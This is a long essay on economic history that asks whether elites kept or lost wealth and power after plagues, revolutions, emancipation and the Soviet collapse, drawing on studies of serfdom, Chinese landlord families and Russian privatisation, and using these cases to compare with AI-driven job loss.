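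English landlords faced a problem much like the one Mancur Olson described for lobbies. All of them gained if wages stayed low, but each also needed workers for his own harvest. A lord who quietly paid above the legal rate got his workers and left the others to keep wages down. Fines for breaking a contract were low enough that many workers risked them for a better-paid job elsewhere.

Serfdom broke down in the same way. About half of England's people were serfs in 1300 and about 35% in 1400, but only a few thousand people were by 1500. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 English manors and found that serfdom declined sharply from the 1350s. Peasants escaped it mostly by moving away. Formal grants of freedom and organised resistance mattered less, even though lords' attempts to collect old dues and the government's new taxes helped to provoke the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

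The right to leave was a lasting gain in power for these peasants because other employers wanted them. A worker whom AI has made unnecessary may be just as free to leave, but has fewer employers to go to.

Not everyone gained power after the plague. Townspeople across Europe blamed Jews for the disease, and killed or expelled about half of the continent's known urban Jewish communities. In the longer run, the regions that lost the most people tended to end up with fewer, larger states. Jedwab and colleagues think survivors' higher incomes gave rulers more to tax, and that rulers used the money to build armies and take over their neighbours. The link between plague deaths and larger states is only a correlation, and much else happened in Europe between 1300 and 1700.

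### Domar, Brenner and the outside option

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour causes serfdom. He reasoned that if land is plentiful and peasants are free, peasants can farm for themselves, which leaves landowners without workers to support them. Landowners therefore have the strongest motive to bind peasants to the land when labour is scarce, and they will do so if the government lets them.

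That seems to fit Russia and much of eastern Europe, but it fits western Europe badly, because serfdom there faded after the plague. The historian Michael Postan had already argued the opposite for England, saying that population loss left farms vacant and opened jobs in town workshops, and that peasants with somewhere else to go could refuse a lord's terms. In 1976 Robert Brenner rejected both accounts. Population had fallen across the continent, yet serfdom declined in some countries and intensified in others, so he concluded that scarcity couldn't be the explanation. He attributed the difference to the balance of power between landlords and peasants.

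*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) showed that Domar and Postan could each be right in different places. In its model, the terms a worker gets depend on the worker's outside option, meaning what the worker can do instead of accepting an employer's or landlord's terms. Suppose living elsewhere is worth *u* to a serf. The lord can spend money on guards, courts and the pursuit of runaways, which reduces the value of refusing by *g*. A serf who refuses then gets only *u* − *g*, so the lord doesn't have to offer terms worth more than that.

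With fewer people farming, grain becomes more expensive and each serf's effort is worth more, so the lord gains more from forcing people to work. But other employers also become keener to hire, which raises *u*, the value of serfs' outside option. In the model, serfs with better alternatives work less hard for the lord, and he gains less from spending money to coerce them. Labour scarcity increases coercion only if it raises the value of what serfs produce by more than it raises their outside option.

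Suppose that before a plague, a serf's output is worth 10 to the lord and leaving would be worth 4 to the serf, a gap of 6. In a region with many growing towns, the plague might raise these values to 12 and 8. The gap shrinks to 4, so the lord gains less from coercion. In a region with few towns and strong foreign demand for grain, the values might become 13 and 5. The gap widens to 8, which gives the lord good reason to hire more guards. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this is roughly why western and eastern Europe diverged. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker cities, and western buyers wanted its grain.

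This answer only partly rebuts Brenner. A town gives peasants an outside option only if it admits runaways and their lord can't drag them back, and both depend on who holds power. In *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, Peters gives one reason why power differed. She argues that serfdom was against the interests of kings, who allowed it mainly where they had little money of their own for war and relied on the nobility to pay.

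Eastern serfdom is hard to explain by the Black Death alone. In many places serfdom intensified only after about 1500, a century and a half after the plague, and central and eastern Europe had probably lost a smaller share of their people than western Europe. Some of the best tests of Domar's idea therefore come from later periods and single countries, where everyone lived under similar laws.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, used a 1757 tax survey to study 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. The state there enforced landlords' rights over serfs and forbade landlords from competing for them. Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. The effect was modest for human labour and much larger when work by the serfs' animals was included. Klein and Ogilvie also found some support for the idea that weak towns gave serfs few alternatives.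 But the survey covers only one point in time, so some other difference between villages may have produced the pattern.

### Forced labour after three Estonian plagues

Tom Raster's *Contagious coercion* (2023) has a better test, because plague struck neighbouring Estonian estates very unevenly. German-speaking nobles owned most of the land, and the Estonian-speaking majority were serfs. Three major plagues struck the country in little more than a century. Its population fell by 44% around the plague of 1601–6 and by 57% around that of 1710–12. Raster found no national total for the plague of 1657.

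Each estate kept contracts that listed every serf household, the land it held and the work it owed. The Swedish crown, which ruled Estonia in the 17th century and disliked serfdom, had ordered landlords to keep these contracts but set no limit on what they could demand. Raster collected thousands of them and calculated how many days of forced labour serfs owed each week per *Haken* of land (about six hectares). By 1732 the average was 27 days. A household with the median holding of half a Haken would have owed almost 14 days of work a week, so it would have had to send more than one person.

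Raster then compared manors within the same parish to see whether those that lost more people later demanded more work. The comparison is fair only if manors that were already harsher didn't also tend to lose more people. Witnesses at the time were baffled by how randomly the plague seemed to strike. In 1710–12 some manors had no deaths, while on others every serf died. Raster found that earlier labour dues, population density, distance to roads, soil and climate all failed to predict the death rate within a county.

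For the plague of 1710–12, he could also use a survey of deaths made for the Russian tsar, whose army had just conquered the country. He used the recorded deaths to predict each manor's population loss, and compared only that predicted loss with later labour dues. This reduces the distortion from people who moved between manors after the plague. For the two earlier plagues, he could only compare population counts from before and after.

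| Plague | Year of contracts | Manors | Average days owed per Haken | Coefficient (standard error) | Extra days for a typical difference in population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–6 | 1638 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.2 |
| 1657 | 1688 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.38 (0.18) | 0.5 |
| 1710–12, simple comparison | 1732 | 460 | 27.5 | 4.31 (0.46) | 2.2 |
| 1710–12, using recorded deaths | 1732 | 391 | 26.9 | 9.39 (4.54) | 5.3 |

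The coefficient is the number of extra days associated with a one-unit increase in Raster's measure of population loss. The last column multiplies it by one standard deviation, a typical gap between manors, to make the plagues easier to compare. After all three plagues, landlords who had lost more serfs demanded more work from the survivors. In the best-documented case, a typical difference in losses added about five days a week per Haken, or a fifth of the average.

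The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the last coefficient runs from about 0.5 to 18. The effects of the first two plagues are small. The average manor in those samples had gained people between the two counts, so the figures mix plague deaths with later recovery.

Raster attributes the result to the serfs' lack of outside options. Estonian towns had lost about as many people as the countryside and presumably needed workers, but the German-speaking elite controlled who could enter them. Landlords helped one another recapture runaways, and language differences made escaped serfs easy to spot. Raster also reports that the effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives and landlords faced less competition for workers. His working paper has no table of estimates for that claim, so the region's history supports it better than the statistics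 do.

The effects lasted long after the plague. Estonian nobles abolished serfdom in 1816–19 but kept demanding labour as rent until mid-century. Once people could legally move, those who did chose manors that demanded on average 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per Haken than the ones they left. In a 2013 survey, people living where the plague had led to heavier forced labour trusted others slightly less (0.08 standard deviations). The nobles kept most of their land until the new Estonian republic expropriated it in 1919.

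### How wealthy families prepared for the next plague

Western elites couldn't hold wages down for long, but they learned to protect their property. Plague kept coming back after 1352, and rich Italian families began to use the *fideicommissum*, which, like an English entail, bound each generation to pass on a fixed set of family properties undivided. Alfani told the Stone Center (2022), an inequality research centre in New York, that these families wanted to protect the lineage because they knew any one member might die. He also said that if the richest 5% keep their fortunes intact, the Gini index can hardly change.

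The families were prepared when plague killed about a third of northern Italy's population in 1629–30. Alfani compares the trend in wealth inequality in five cities that the plague hit with the trend in Cherasco, a nearby city that escaped it, and finds no clear difference. Verona lost about 61% of its people and Padua about 59%, but neither had a lasting fall in inequality. In Bergamo, the Gini index fell from 0.723 in 1610 to 0.715 in 1640, then rose to 0.764 by 1700. Unusually detailed records from Ivrea show that inequality fell during the plague but was above its old level by 1632.

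Wages didn't rise either. They stayed flat in Milan, which lost 46% of its people, and in the Spanish city of Valencia, which lost about a third in 1647–48. Alfani and Marco Percoco suggest that the plague reduced demand for workers as well as supply. It killed skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organised production, and survivors moved their money out of industry and into land. Northern Europe had suffered much less and took over some of Italy's markets. Alfani concedes that much of this explanation is hypothetical.

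In the land-and-labour model, a 29% fall in productivity would cancel the wage gain from losing half the workforce. But rents would still halve relative to wages, so weak demand for labour can't fully explain why wealth stayed so concentrated. Undivided inheritance explains much of the rest.

### Epidemics that left workers no better off

Spain already had plenty of land and few people before the Black Death, so the loss of population damaged trade and left farms without workers rather than relieving pressure on the land. Income per head fell and did not permanently pass its old level until after 1820. According to Alfani, income inequality also rose for about four decades before falling until around 1430, although the evidence is a crude index that divides output per head by wages.

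Egypt's farmers relied on irrigation canals and dykes that took many workers to maintain. When the plague killed those workers, the system fell into disrepair, fields flooded and harvests shrank. Wages in Cairo seem to have jumped at first and then declined over the following century.

In 16th-century Mexico, smallpox, measles and other diseases that arrived with Europeans may have killed more than 80% of the population in some areas. Real wages stayed flat for the rest of the century, although the land-and-labour model would predict an enormous rise. The Spanish authorities probably kept pay down by forcing people to work. Wages began to rise only in the early 17th century, when the colony loosened its controls on labour.

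The 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, but that was only 2.5% to 5% of the world's population. In the model, losing 5% of workers would raise wages by less than 3%. But the disease may have infected a third of humanity, and manual workers lost their income when they fell ill or when businesses closed. Alfani reports in his Economics Observatory article that income inequality rose in Italy, and that in Sweden four people entered the poorhouse for every one who died of the influenza. The 1918 influenza is closer to an AI shock than the Black Death is, because many people lost their earnings while labour remained plentiful.

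Epidemics could also reduce measured poverty by killing poor people. Plague increasingly did this from the late 15th century, partly because city governments expelled the poor or locked them up at the first sign of disease. Cholera did the same in the crowded cities of the 19th century. If the poorest people die, measured inequality falls even though nobody has gained anything. Cholera did eventually lead to better water systems, once officials understood that it spread through dirty water. Alfani told the Stone Center that political leaders supported these systems because they didn't want cholera in their own cities, but that the poor benefited most.

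Alfani uses these cases to challenge Walter Scheidel, who counts plague among the few forces that have greatly reduced inequality. Alfani accepts that the Black Death did so, and that Justinian's Plague in the 6th century may have too. But he argues that Scheidel explains how a plague can reduce inequality, not why most plagues didn't. Unlike a world war or the fall of an empire, an epidemic leaves property and institutions largely in place, so its effect depends much more on the laws and customs that govern work and inheritance.

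Scheidel and Alfani disagree less about the plague than about how far people can reduce inequality without a catastrophe. Scheidel himself blames forced labour for the flat wages in Mexico, and writes that "microbes and markets had to operate in tandem" for plague to reduce inequality. Alfani points to the taxes and welfare states that kept inequality low for decades after 1945 as evidence that deliberate policy can do a lot to limit it.

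## Who ended up on top after revolutions and expropriations?

Revolutions are a harder test than plagues of whether incumbents can recover, because revolutionaries seize property that a plague would leave with its owners or their heirs. New rulers in China, France and Russia took land from the old elite, and the American Civil War ended slaveholders' ownership of about 4 million people. Each upheaval reduced some kind of inequality, but none gave ordinary people a secure share of political power within a generation.

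| | Levelling | Elite turnover | Dispersal of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| China after 1949 | Very large in land | Lasting in government, but old elite families recovered economically by the third generation | None that lasted |
| France after 1789 | Probably modest, and reversed by 1914 | Partial, with a noble comeback after 1815 | Legal equality early, mass voting mainly from 1848 |
| Russia after 1917 | Very large, until the Soviet collapse | Nearly complete in government | A few months |
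| American South after 1865 | Large losses for slaveholders, freedom for the enslaved | Little | Substantial for a few decades, then reversed |

### Three generations of Chinese landlord families

In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) followed rural Chinese families across three generations. The grandparents, born before 1940, grew up before the Communists took power in 1949. The parents, born between 1940 and 1965, grew up during or soon after the Communist takeover and the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's 1966–76 campaign against old elites and ideas. The children, born between 1966 and 1990, mostly came of age as markets returned.

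The economists measured landholding using county gazetteers, local chronicles that often record how much land each rural class held just before and after the Communists redistributed it. They found usable figures for 639 of China's 1,434 rural counties. They took incomes and schooling from the China Family Panel Studies, a household survey that covered 26,400 adults in rural counties in 2010.

Class labels connect the two sources. During the land reform of 1947–53, local committees labelled every rural family, from landlord down to hired labourer. Children inherited their father's label, and officials kept it on file for decades, so people could still report it in 2010. Alesina and colleagues counted landlords and rich peasants as the old elite. About 5% of the rural sample came from such families.

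Before the reform, landlords owned about six times as much land per person as poor peasants. The reform cut the average county's Gini index for land from 0.5 to under 0.1. In about two-thirds of the counties, poor peasants ended up with slightly more land per person than the former landlords. The gazetteers give totals by class, so these indexes miss differences between families within a class, but the fall is far too large for this omission to explain.

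The peasants didn't keep their new farms for long. By the late 1950s the state had moved almost all farmland into collectives. Landholding was still equal because families no longer owned land, but those who had briefly owned their farms now worked under party officials.

The old elite lost its advantage in education a little later. Among people who finished school before the Cultural Revolution, those from elite families were about 10 percentage points more likely to have completed secondary school, when few rural people did. The government then closed nearly all senior high schools and colleges from 1966 to 1968, kept most universities shut until 1972, and admitted students largely by class label. The gap disappeared, and it reversed among people born after 1955.

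In 2010, the landlords' children still earned about 18% less than other people of their generation in the same county. They were less likely to belong to the Communist Party and more likely to have gone hungry in the famine of 1959–61.

The landlords' grandchildren earned 1,912 yuan a year more than others of the same age in the same county, about 16% of the average income. They had also spent 0.75 more years in school, an advantage of about 11%. McGill University's abstract for a 2023 talk by Marlon Seror, one of the economists, gives a lower income premium of 12% and the same schooling advantage. The later income figure is safer to use.

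### How much advantage the grandchildren had

Alesina and colleagues also used the 16% premium to estimate that someone whose grandparents were in the richest tenth had a 14.5% chance of being in it too. The equivalent figure is 14.1% for the United States, 13.0% for Russia, 11.1% for Canada and 10.1% for Taiwan.

If family background made no difference, the chance of reaching the top tenth would be 10%. So the Chinese elite's grandchildren were about one and a half times as likely as anyone else to reach it, but more than 85% of them didn't. A premium of 12% would imply a somewhat smaller advantage.

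The comparison between countries is rough because none of these figures comes from observing who stayed in the top tenth over three generations. The economists derived the Chinese figure from the income gap. For the other countries, they took data on parents and children and assumed that the odds were the same one generation earlier. A 0.4-point difference between China and the United States therefore means very little. Two revolutions aimed at destroying inherited advantage left rural China about as mobile as some ordinary market economies, and that finding is more robust. China might have been even less mobile without them, since genealogies suggest that families there rose and fell slowly between 1300 and 1900.

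### Why the families recovered

The evidence suggests that hidden wealth doesn't explain the recovery of the landlords' families. Secret reserves should have helped them through the famine, but they coped worse than other families. Collectivisation also made any concealed land or equipment nearly useless, because nobody could legally own it. When collectives handed out farm tools again in the 1980s, they usually held lotteries or auctions rather than returning the tools to former owners. Money from relatives elsewhere doesn't explain the recovery either, since the landlords' grandchildren were slightly less likely than others to receive it.

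Alesina and colleagues find two better explanations in the skills and attitudes that parents passed on at home. Although the landlords' children had less schooling than their peers, they did better on a reading test, by about as much as two extra years of school would predict. The grandchildren were more likely to say that success depends on hard work, and they worked about 235 more hours a year. These differences in attitude were largest among people who lived with their parents and nearly vanished among those whose parents had died. Adjusting for values and attitudes reduced the income premium by 75%.

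That adjustment doesn't prove that attitudes caused the higher pay, because people who earn well may come to believe in effort. But adolescents from these families held similar views before they had earned anything. Inherited traits are harder to rule out. In an August 2020 draft, *Persistence through Revolutions*, the economists conceded that they had no direct evidence for or against this explanation. They later argued that the pattern among people who had lost their parents made genes unlikely to be the main cause.

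Kinship networks were the other route. Descendants of the old elite were more likely to marry one another and to live with parents and grandparents. A one-standard-deviation increase in a county's clan strength was also associated with a 31% larger income premium for them. Clan strength here means how far a county's people shared a few surnames, with more weight on rare ones. Communist Party families had no such advantage in counties with strong clans.

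Migration may have mattered too. The 2021 revision of the study found that the old elite's descendants were no more likely to move than other people, but the 2023 abstract describes them as either moving towards opportunities or staying to benefit from kin. The economists therefore appear to have changed their minds.

None of this would have raised incomes if the economy hadn't rewarded it. Universities brought back competitive entrance exams in 1977, and private business became legal again from 1978. The premium was larger for people who had spent more of their careers in this new economy. If AI made reading skills and long hours less valuable, it would be harder to recover this way. Having useful relatives would lose less of its value. If AI only eliminated jobs, the rich would also keep their property, unlike the Chinese landlords.

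### The lost generation and the new party elite

The revolution still mattered even though the families recovered, because expropriation was a mostly permanent loss for two of the three generations. A landlord who lost his farm in 1950 didn't get it back when his grandson opened a shop in 1990. The landlord's children grew up poor, had worse access to schools and jobs, and were still behind 60 years later.

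The grandchildren recovered income but not control of the state. The Communist Party limits its membership to around 6% of the population, and the old elite's descendants rarely belong to party families. Their income premium was about 71% as large as that of party households.

Income inequality has returned as well. Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2019 that the richest tenth's share of Chinese income rose from 27% in 1978 to 41% in 2015. China therefore had extreme levelling that was later partly reversed, and a lasting change in who governed. The ability to block the party's decisions never spread to many people outside it.

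### Wealth and privilege after the French Revolution

French revolutionaries attacked legal privilege more thoroughly than private wealth. From 1789 they abolished the dues that peasants owed to lords, the tax exemptions of nobles and clergy, and the guilds that controlled entry to trades. They also confiscated the land of the Church and of nobles who had fled, but sold most of it at auction, so it went to people with money. Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson (2021) found that districts where the state sold more Church land had more productive farms by the mid-19th century, and more unequal landholding.

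Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal (2006) used estate tax records to measure wealth in Paris from 1807. The richest 1% held about half of the city's wealth early in the nineteenth century and roughly two-thirds by 1914. The records begin too late to show how much the Revolution reduced inequality, but they show that wealth became more concentrated afterwards despite its legal reforms.

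Equal inheritance didn't stop wealth from concentrating in 19th-century Paris. Napoleon's civil code of 1804 required parents to leave most of their property to their children in equal shares. Similar customs had helped to break up estates after the Black Death, but in Paris, industrial and financial fortunes grew faster than families divided them.

The holders of the largest fortunes did change. In *Capital and Ideology*, Piketty finds that aristocratic names made up about 50% of the top 0.1% of Parisian inheritances in 1780, 25% in 1810, 40–45% under the monarchies of 1815–48, and about 10% by the early 20th century. The restored monarchy helped nobles recover by compensating them in 1825 for confiscated land. Industrialists and financiers eventually replaced the nobles, but this took more than a century, and wealth became more concentrated in the meantime.

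Political power took a long time to spread as well. The revolutionaries introduced a broad male vote in 1792, but by the 1840s property requirements limited the electorate to about 250,000 men. Another revolution, in 1848, expanded the electorate to about 9 million. French women gained the right to vote only in 1944.

The best evidence that radical reform can open up an economy comes from the parts of Germany that French armies occupied after 1792. The occupiers weakened guilds, ended many noble privileges and introduced equality before the law. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2011) used the share of people living in towns to estimate prosperity, because reliable income figures don't exist for the period. Towns later grew faster in the occupied areas, especially after 1850, when industrialisation gave newcomers more opportunities to use their freedom.

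A simple comparison could mislead if the French had chosen to reform places that were already promising. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the armies chose their targets for military and political reasons, so the occupation works somewhat like an experiment. Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley (2016) dispute the study's reading of German history, including its dates for the reforms. German states also introduced their own reforms in these decades, which makes the French contribution hard to isolate.

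If the finding is right, it supports a version of Mancur Olson's argument that upheaval can free an economy from groups that block change. But the German towns benefited because an outside army abolished specific privileges. War alone would have left the guilds' legal powers in place, just as an AI shock alone would leave professional licensing. Faster urban growth, even if many newcomers shared in it, isn't evidence that inequality fell or that more people had a say in government.

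### Slaveholders' families after emancipation

Emancipation destroyed one form of wealth almost completely. Wealth statistics had counted enslaved people as property, so the figures show the end of slavery as an enormous loss, even though 4 million people had gained the right to their own labour.

*The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white Southern families who had been equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those who had owned more slaves had lost substantially more wealth by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

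"Caught up" here means caught up with other families that had been equally rich before the war. The comparison isolates the effect of losing slaves, but it doesn't measure the gap between former slaveholders and the people they had enslaved. It also doesn't show how the war affected rich Southerners as a group, since all the families compared had lived through the same defeat.

The sons recovered largely through connections, often by marrying into other former slaveholding families. In a 2019 working paper, Ager and colleagues judged that skills and entrepreneurship mattered less. Chinese landlord families seem to have relied on both skills and kin, so an old elite may not need particular talent to recover if its members keep helping one another. The federal government freed the Southern slaveholders' slaves but let most slaveholders keep or recover their land, whereas Chinese landlords lost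 theirs. In 1865 President Andrew Johnson ordered officials to return plantations that the army had begun dividing among freed families, and many of those families ended up farming the same land for a share of the crop.

Political power spread much further for a time. Black men gained the vote across the South in 1867, and around 2,000 held public office over the next decade, from local sheriff to United States senator. Federal troops helped to protect these gains, but that protection was unreliable, and white Democrats used violence and fraud to retake the state governments. From 1890 they wrote new rules that removed most Black voters from the rolls. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Most Black Southerners couldn't vote freely again until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

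Many of the old slaveholders had stayed in office throughout. Luna Bellani, Anselm Hager and Stephan Maurer (2022) traced the families of Texas state legislators between 1860 and 1900 and found that former slaveholders and their descendants made up more than half of nearly every legislature until the late 1890s. The proportion may have differed elsewhere, since Texas had a smaller Black population than much of the Deep South. These families didn't need their slave wealth to win elections, and their hold on office helps to explain how they could protect the wealth they still had.

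### Russia and the iron law of oligarchy

The Bolsheviks, the party that seized power in Russia in October 1917, removed the old rulers more completely than the French had. They executed the tsar, took over the banks and endorsed the peasants' seizure of noble land. Filip Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018) estimate that the richest tenth received nearly half of Russian income in 1905 and between a fifth and a quarter in the Soviet period. Some professional families did better than the nobles, and the political scientist Tomila Lankina finds that many descendants of the tsarist educated classes remained in the professions as doctors, teachers and engineers.

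Power spread widely in Russia for a few months in 1917. Peasants divided up estates, workers formed factory committees, and elected councils called soviets ran many towns. In November the country elected an assembly to write a constitution, and the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote. They let the assembly meet once, in January 1918, and then closed it. In March 1921 the government sent the army against sailors at the Kronstadt naval base who had demanded free elections to the soviets. The party banned organised factions among its own members that same month. At the end of the 1920s it began forcing peasants off the land they had taken in 1917 and into collective farms.

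In 1911, six years before the revolution, the sociologist Robert Michels published a theory that fits this sequence. In *Political Parties* he asked why Europe's socialist parties had such entrenched leaders despite being committed to equality. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. He concluded that a few people end up controlling any large organisation, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

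Michels summed up his argument as "who says organization, says oligarchy". In his account, a hundred thousand members can't negotiate a contract or decide what to print in tomorrow's newspaper, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's money, newspapers and meeting agendas. Most members are too busy to check on them, and many are grateful to have someone else do the work. Leaders who would otherwise return to factory work have a strong reason to stay in office. They start to avoid risks to the organisation, even when those risks would serve its original purpose.

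People rarely defeat an established elite without organising, but the organisation that helps them win also produces new leaders who are hard to remove. An upheaval may therefore fail to disperse power even if it topples the old elite. The left accelerationists' plan has this weakness because it depends on an organised movement.

Michels probably overstated his case by calling it a law. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman (1956) studied an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for decades and officials regularly lost elections. Printers were well paid and knew one another socially, so a defeated official could return to his trade without losing much money or status. Strong local branches also gave the opposition somewhere to organise. In a country, too, voters can choose between parties even if each party is oligarchic. Russians lost that choice when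 the Bolsheviks banned their rivals, and Bolsheviks who disliked their leaders had no other party to join.

### How long revolutionary regimes last

Governments born of violent social revolution have been unusually hard to dislodge. Levitsky and Way (2022) report in *Revolution and Dictatorship* that Soviet communism lasted 74 years and Mexico's revolutionary regime 85, while those in China, Cuba and Vietnam were still in power after more than six decades. Among modern states, only a few Persian Gulf monarchies have lasted as long. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and Casey, 2020) draws on all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and also finds that those born of violent social revolution last especially long.

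The political scientists trace this durability to the conflict that revolutions provoke. When revolutionaries seize property and attack old institutions, their enemies fight back, often with foreign help. The new rulers respond by building a disciplined party and a loyal army, and by destroying landowners, churches and other groups that could organise resistance. According to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*, they also found that strong ruling parties are more often a result of revolution than its cause, which counts against the objection that strong parties are simply good at both winning revolutions and keeping power.

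Hungary's communist government of 1919 lasted 133 days before a Romanian invasion ended it. The famous revolutionary governments are the ones that survived their early wars, so a new one can't count on lasting as long.

This explanation also suggests why revolutions so often levelled wealth without dispersing power. Landowners, churches and independent armies can block redistribution, so revolutionaries who want equality have a reason to destroy them. But these groups can also block a dictator, so once they are gone, the government can give land to peasants and take it back a few years later, as the Chinese and Soviet governments both did.

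Revolutions that aim to disperse power are easier to reverse. Stanford University's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions* summarises political scientist Killian Clarke's data on 114 revolutions since 1900. Opponents later overthrew nearly one in three democratic revolutions and restored some version of the old regime, a far higher rate than for leftist or ethno-nationalist ones. Clarke thinks unarmed democratic movements are vulnerable because they abandon the kind of power they won with, such as mass protest. In Egypt, crowds drove out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army that had backed him remained intact and removed his elected successor two years later.

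## Who gained when communist states and older empires collapsed?

When a state collapses, nobody is fully in charge of who loses property and who receives it, as a revolutionary party would be after taking power. Property therefore tends to go to the people already closest to it. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the state owned nearly all the factories, mines and oil fields. Within five years most had private owners, many of whom had run the same businesses before the collapse.

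### How Russia's state companies reached a few owners

Inflation wiped out almost all of ordinary Russians' savings just as the state began to privatize its companies, so few people could afford to bid for them. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and by 1996 prices were almost 5,000 times as high as in 1990. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that household financial assets, mostly savings accounts, were worth 70–80% of a year's national income in 1990.

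The government therefore gave shares away. From October 1992 every citizen could collect a voucher and exchange it for shares, put it in an investment fund or sell it. In *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argued that privatisation had to be fast because large early benefits would win people over to reform. It also had to get past the managers and workers who could obstruct it. According to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*, they could take 25% of their company for free or buy 51% at 1.7 times its book value, a very low price after so much inflation. The state usually set aside another 29% for voucher auctions.

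By July 1994 two-thirds of Russian industry was private and 40 million Russians held shares, according to a later book by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, also called *Privatizing Russia*. Managers took about a fifth of the shares in 16,000 large companies and employees took about 40%, while only 22% went to voucher auctions, according to a former government adviser writing in The Moscow Times (*Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around*, 2010).

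This wide ownership didn't last. A voucher sold for nearly 50,000 roubles (less than $30) in March 1994 and 20,000 that June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. Many employers were paying wages months late, so people sold vouchers and shares for cash. Managers were well placed to buy, since they often kept the company's share register and could pressure employees who wanted to sell to outsiders. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes a cruder method at the gas monopoly Gazprom, which acquired 10% of its own shares for vouchers, then sold those shares very cheaply to firms owned largely by its executives' relatives and associates.

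The second transfer is more notorious. In 1995 the government was desperate for money, and parliament had banned it from selling oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that businessmen lend to the government and hold shares in state companies as security. The scheme, called loans for shares, had four steps:

1. An auction decided who could lend against each block of shares. The organisers often won their own auctions and disqualified rivals. On the day that Surgutneftegaz, a Siberian oil company, held its auction, the local airport closed, and the company's own pension fund won.
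2. The winners lent the government about $800 million in total and took charge of shares in 12 companies.
3. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loans, and didn't.
4. The lenders could then sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit. They usually sold them to themselves.

Treisman compares what the state received for the five most important stakes with their stock-market value in October 1995.

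| Company | Stake | Winner | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKoil | 5% | Its managers | $41m | $383m | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | Its managers | $88m | $288m | 69% |
| Yukos | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | $160m | $291m | 45% |
| Sibneft | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | $107m | $128m | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin | $230m | $264m | 13% |

Soviet-era managers got the biggest discounts. They paid $542 million less than market value, while the three outside businessmen, whom Russians called oligarchs, paid $185 million less. Surgutneftegaz's buyer also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax debts, which could cancel out its discount. Even so, LUKoil's managers alone gained more than the three oligarchs combined.

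Treisman concludes that the scandal explains little of Russia's inequality. The stakes auctioned made up at most a tenth of the stock market's value, and only 8 of Russia's 87 dollar billionaires in 2008 had taken part. He adds that anyone who put $150 million into Russian shares in September 1998 would have had $8.4 billion by May 2008. Hardly any Russians had that much to invest, or the political protection to keep what they bought, but those with cash and contacts could get rich in the ruined economy even without a rigged auction.

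*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that 22 business groups controlled 42% of the jobs and 39% of the sales in a sample of about 1,700 large Russian firms by 2003. Their share of the whole economy was probably smaller, because the sample consisted of the largest firms in 45 sectors.

Housing ownership stayed more widespread. The state let tenants take ownership of their flats for free, and private housing grew from under 50% of national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015. A family could live in its flat whatever its market price, and no manager could dilute its stake by issuing new shares. Many ordinary Russians thus kept their homes but lost their company shares, whose value depended on honest courts and company accounts.

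### How far inequality rose

According to Novokmet and colleagues, the richest tenth's share of Russian income rose from under 25% in 1990–91 to more than 45% in 1996. The bottom half's share fell from about 30% to under 10%, largely because pensions and low wages didn't keep up with prices. By 2015 it had recovered to only about 18%. The top 1% received under 6% of all income in 1989. Their share had reached roughly 16% by 1996 and stood above 26% in 2008, before settling at 20–22%.

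The figures for the 1990s are the least certain, because Russia has published national tax tables only since 2008 and the economists used these to correct older household surveys. Inequality in Russia clearly rose, though, and they find that it rose much more than in China or the ex-communist countries of eastern Europe.

Much of the new wealth left Russia. The country's exports exceeded its imports by an average of nearly 10% of national income a year between 1993 and 2015, yet its recorded net foreign assets reached only about 25% of national income. To estimate Russians' offshore wealth, Novokmet and colleagues added up the unexplained gaps in the balance of payments and the transactions that Russia's central bank considered fictitious. Their estimate for 2015 was about 85% of national income, with a range of 55% to 100%. That is roughly as much as the financial assets Russian households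 held at home.

### Why insiders below the top gained most

The Soviet *nomenklatura* was the class of officials and managers whose appointments needed the Communist Party's approval. With their families, they made up 1–3% of the population.

Braguinsky (2009), in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, traced the careers of 296 leading tycoons of the 1990s and classed 132 as insiders. Of these, 60 had already been running the business that made them prominent, 58 had been officials, and 14 were relatives or long-time colleagues of the others. The remaining 164, the outsiders, were on average ten years younger and more likely to have attended an elite college. Nearly half of the outsiders made their first fortunes in finance, often by founding banks of a kind the Soviet Union hadn't allowed. Some belonged to groups the Soviet system had kept out of senior posts, notably Jews.

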